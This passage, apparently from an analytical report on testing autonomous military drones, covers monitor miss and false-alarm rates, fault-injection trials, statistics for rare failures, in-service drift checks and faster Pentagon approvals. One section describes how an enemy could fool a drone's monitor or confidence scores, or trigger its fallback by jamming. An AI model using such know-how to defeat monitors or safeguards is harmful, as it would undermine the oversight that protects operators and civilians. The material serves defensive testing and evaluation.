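A programme with these figures should spend its money on the monitor or on planning better routes. Perfecting the response would barely help.

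However, a more sensitive monitor usually causes more false alarms. If the original monitor raises a false alarm on 3% of the missions that stay inside the envelope, 1,000 missions produce 16 genuine alarms and about 29 false ones. If halving the misses raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the same number of missions produces 18 genuine alarms and 98 false ones. A commander might then switch the monitor off, as the F-16 pilot predicted, and the exits that occur on one mission in 50 would all go unhandled.

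The calculation also assumes that the response is as reliable in a real exit as in the test that produced the 1% figure. Jamming could both push the drone off course and prevent it from finding its way home. If the response failed in 20% of real exits, about one mission in 140 would end in an unhandled exit, and improving the response would be well worth the money.

### Provoking rare conditions

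To measure a miss rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points, testers need about 246 exits. Waiting for these to happen naturally would take 12,300 missions. To show that the response works at least 99% of the time, testers need 299 successes in a row, by the formula for trials that allow no errors. The monitor triggers the response on only 1.6% of missions, so it would take about 18,700 missions to get 299 trials.

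Fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a failure, avoids the wait. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends giving testers an interface through which they can alter sensor readings, introduce software faults and override commands, with an emergency stop. For the example drone, the tests might include:

| Trigger | How testers cause it | What they measure |
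|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Cut the link, then repeat with a link that drops in and out | Time to respond, and whether the drone keeps switching between responses |
| Jammed navigation | Remove the satellite signal on a test bench, then jam it on an approved range | How far the drone drifts before it reaches a recovery point |
| Dirty lens | Coat the lens with thin, medium and thick films of mud | Share of unusable images that pass the lens check |
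| Unfamiliar vehicle | Park vehicles that the developers have not seen, including lookalikes | Share that receive a known label |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat an old reading that is still within the normal range | Time until the monitor detects the fault |

The last test matters because many monitors check only that a component is still sending data and that its readings are plausible. If the altitude reading freezes at 500 metres while the drone descends, it still passes both checks.

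Testers must also combine triggers. With five triggers in each of six mission phases, there are 30 single cases and 60 pairs. Running each case 299 times takes nearly 27,000 runs, which is practical only in simulation. Testing pairs can reveal conflicts between backups. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden area.

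The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that injected faults may not reproduce the complexity of real conditions, so testers should repeat some of the simulated cases in flight. Suppose the simulation predicts that the drone turns for home 3 seconds after the link timer expires, but 25 flights give an average of 3.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.1 seconds, so the difference is far too large to be chance. The drone still meets its five-second limit, but the simulation has left something out. Testers should find the cause before they trust the simulation for triggers they can't test in flight.

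Lockheed Martin (2026) reported in August that an AI agent trained in simulation flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 used for research, on 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. The agent used data from a sensor pod already in service. The flights are good evidence that such an agent can fly a real aircraft with real sensor data. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, because even 27 faultless intercepts would show only that the failure rate was below about 11%. A trial of the fallback would also have to record how often the fallback was triggered and whether it worked.

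Run-time assurance can make such trials safer. If testers have already verified an outer backup that brings the drone home, they can provoke failures in the recogniser or the flight software with less risk of losing the aircraft.

### When an enemy causes the fallback

The figure of one mission in 240 does not apply if an enemy chooses the conditions, because an enemy who finds a weakness can exploit it on every mission.

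People can manipulate a network's reported confidence by altering its inputs. Hein's team, for example, scaled up random noise until their networks classified it with very high confidence. An enemy could benefit from making the drone confident in a wrong label, or from making it abstain. If the drone returns "unknown" for every launcher, it will not attack any of them, and the extra deferrals may overwhelm the operator. If the drone flies home whenever its link fails, an enemy can end the mission by jamming the link.

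If commanders removed a fallback because the enemy could trigger it, the drone would continue with an unreliable label or without supervision, which could be worse than losing a mission. It is better to reduce what the enemy gains by triggering the fallback. A drone that loses its link could lock its missile and continue to take photographs on a route the operator has already approved. Jamming would then prevent an attack but not the reconnaissance. If several drones start returning "unknown" in the same area within minutes, the system should alert the operator to possible interference. The monitor should use more than one source of evidence, so that the enemy can't defeat it by manipulating a single sensor or score.

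The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends repeated tests against simulated adversaries, but notes that real enemies may behave differently. For the drone, an independent team should try to make it act on a wrong label, and also to make it abandon missions it could have completed. The requirement could state the team's time, equipment and knowledge of the system, and limit how often the team may succeed at each task. A pass would show only that this team did not find a serious weakness with those resources. Testers should report the result separately from the failure rates for random faults, and repeat the exercise as methods of attack improve.

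### Checks in service

The same guidebook says future autonomous systems will probably need testing after acceptance, because they often cannot be tested completely beforehand and many of the worst failures are very rare.

A unit can do a simple check for drift, a gradual change in conditions or performance, by comparing the abstention rate in service with the rate in the trial. If the drone returned "unknown" for 20% of vehicles in the trial, the unit should expect about 40 such results among 200 independent vehicles, with a standard deviation of 5.7. A count of 60 would be strong evidence of a change, perhaps in the terrain, the camera or the enemy's behaviour. But this check misses confident errors, so the unit also needs the random identity checks described earlier.

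Units should also look for cases in which the monitor failed to act. Analysts can compare flight logs with weather records and maps to find missions that left the envelope without an alarm. Otherwise, a programme will have a record of every fallback but no estimate of the miss rate, which matters most in the failure chain.

A record of successes can be hard to interpret. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves by Auto GCAS in F-22 fighters, while Lockheed Martin counts one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one disputed case, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The F-22 version uses a fixed minimum altitude instead of a terrain map, and Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis. A drone programme should therefore define a successful fallback before fielding,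 and record the image, scores, sensor readings and outcome each time. Common definitions would also make the incident repository proposed in the Senate bill more useful.

Changes made to fix problems found in service need their own tests. In 2016, the squadron that had flight-tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. If developers retrain the drone's network, testers will also have to remeasure the distance score's miss and false-alarm rates, because the score depends on the network's features.

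### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing may have less money for this work, because the department's 2026 budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's defence bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". A smaller office could still replay recorded images through a new network, but jamming trials and adversary teams need ranges, aircraft and specialists.

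The department also wants faster approvals for systems that defend against drones. In September, its head, Pete Hegseth, told commanders in a signed memorandum to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov. Once a system has passed a safety review for one use case, the armed services may repeat the review only if a material change has introduced a new risk. Officials must accept relevant test results from other parts of the government and issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates "low or manageable risk". Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on how troops may use these systems.

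The case for fielding a system before testing is finished is strong when attacks are frequent. Suppose drones attack a base once a month, each attack has a 20% chance of killing someone, and a new defence would halve that chance. Six more months of testing would then mean 0.6 additional deadly attacks on average. If the system, fielded now, had a 5% chance of causing a deadly accident during those months, it would be better to field it now. But if the base expected only one attack every ten years, the delay would mean 0.005 additional deadly attacks on average, and it would be better to finish the tests.

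The slow fielding of Auto GCAS is another argument for speed. The Air Force began fielding it about 19 years after the 1995 pilot study, and roughly a third of F-16s still lacked it in 2022. Testing may explain only part of that delay, but pilots flew without the protection in the meantime.

The rule against repeated reviews is sensible for an unchanged missile lock or link timer. It is riskier for a recogniser, because a system that protects a desert base may perform differently near a busy airport, even if the officials treat both as the same use case. A retrained network, a new sensor or a different mix of air traffic should therefore count as a material change.

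Interim approvals can also work well if they have an expiry date and restrict where and how troops may use the system. Officials should know how large a failure rate the tests could have missed. If testers trigger the fallback 30 times and it works every time, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. That may be acceptable for a system that only alerts an operator, but not for one that fires by itself near civilian aircraft.
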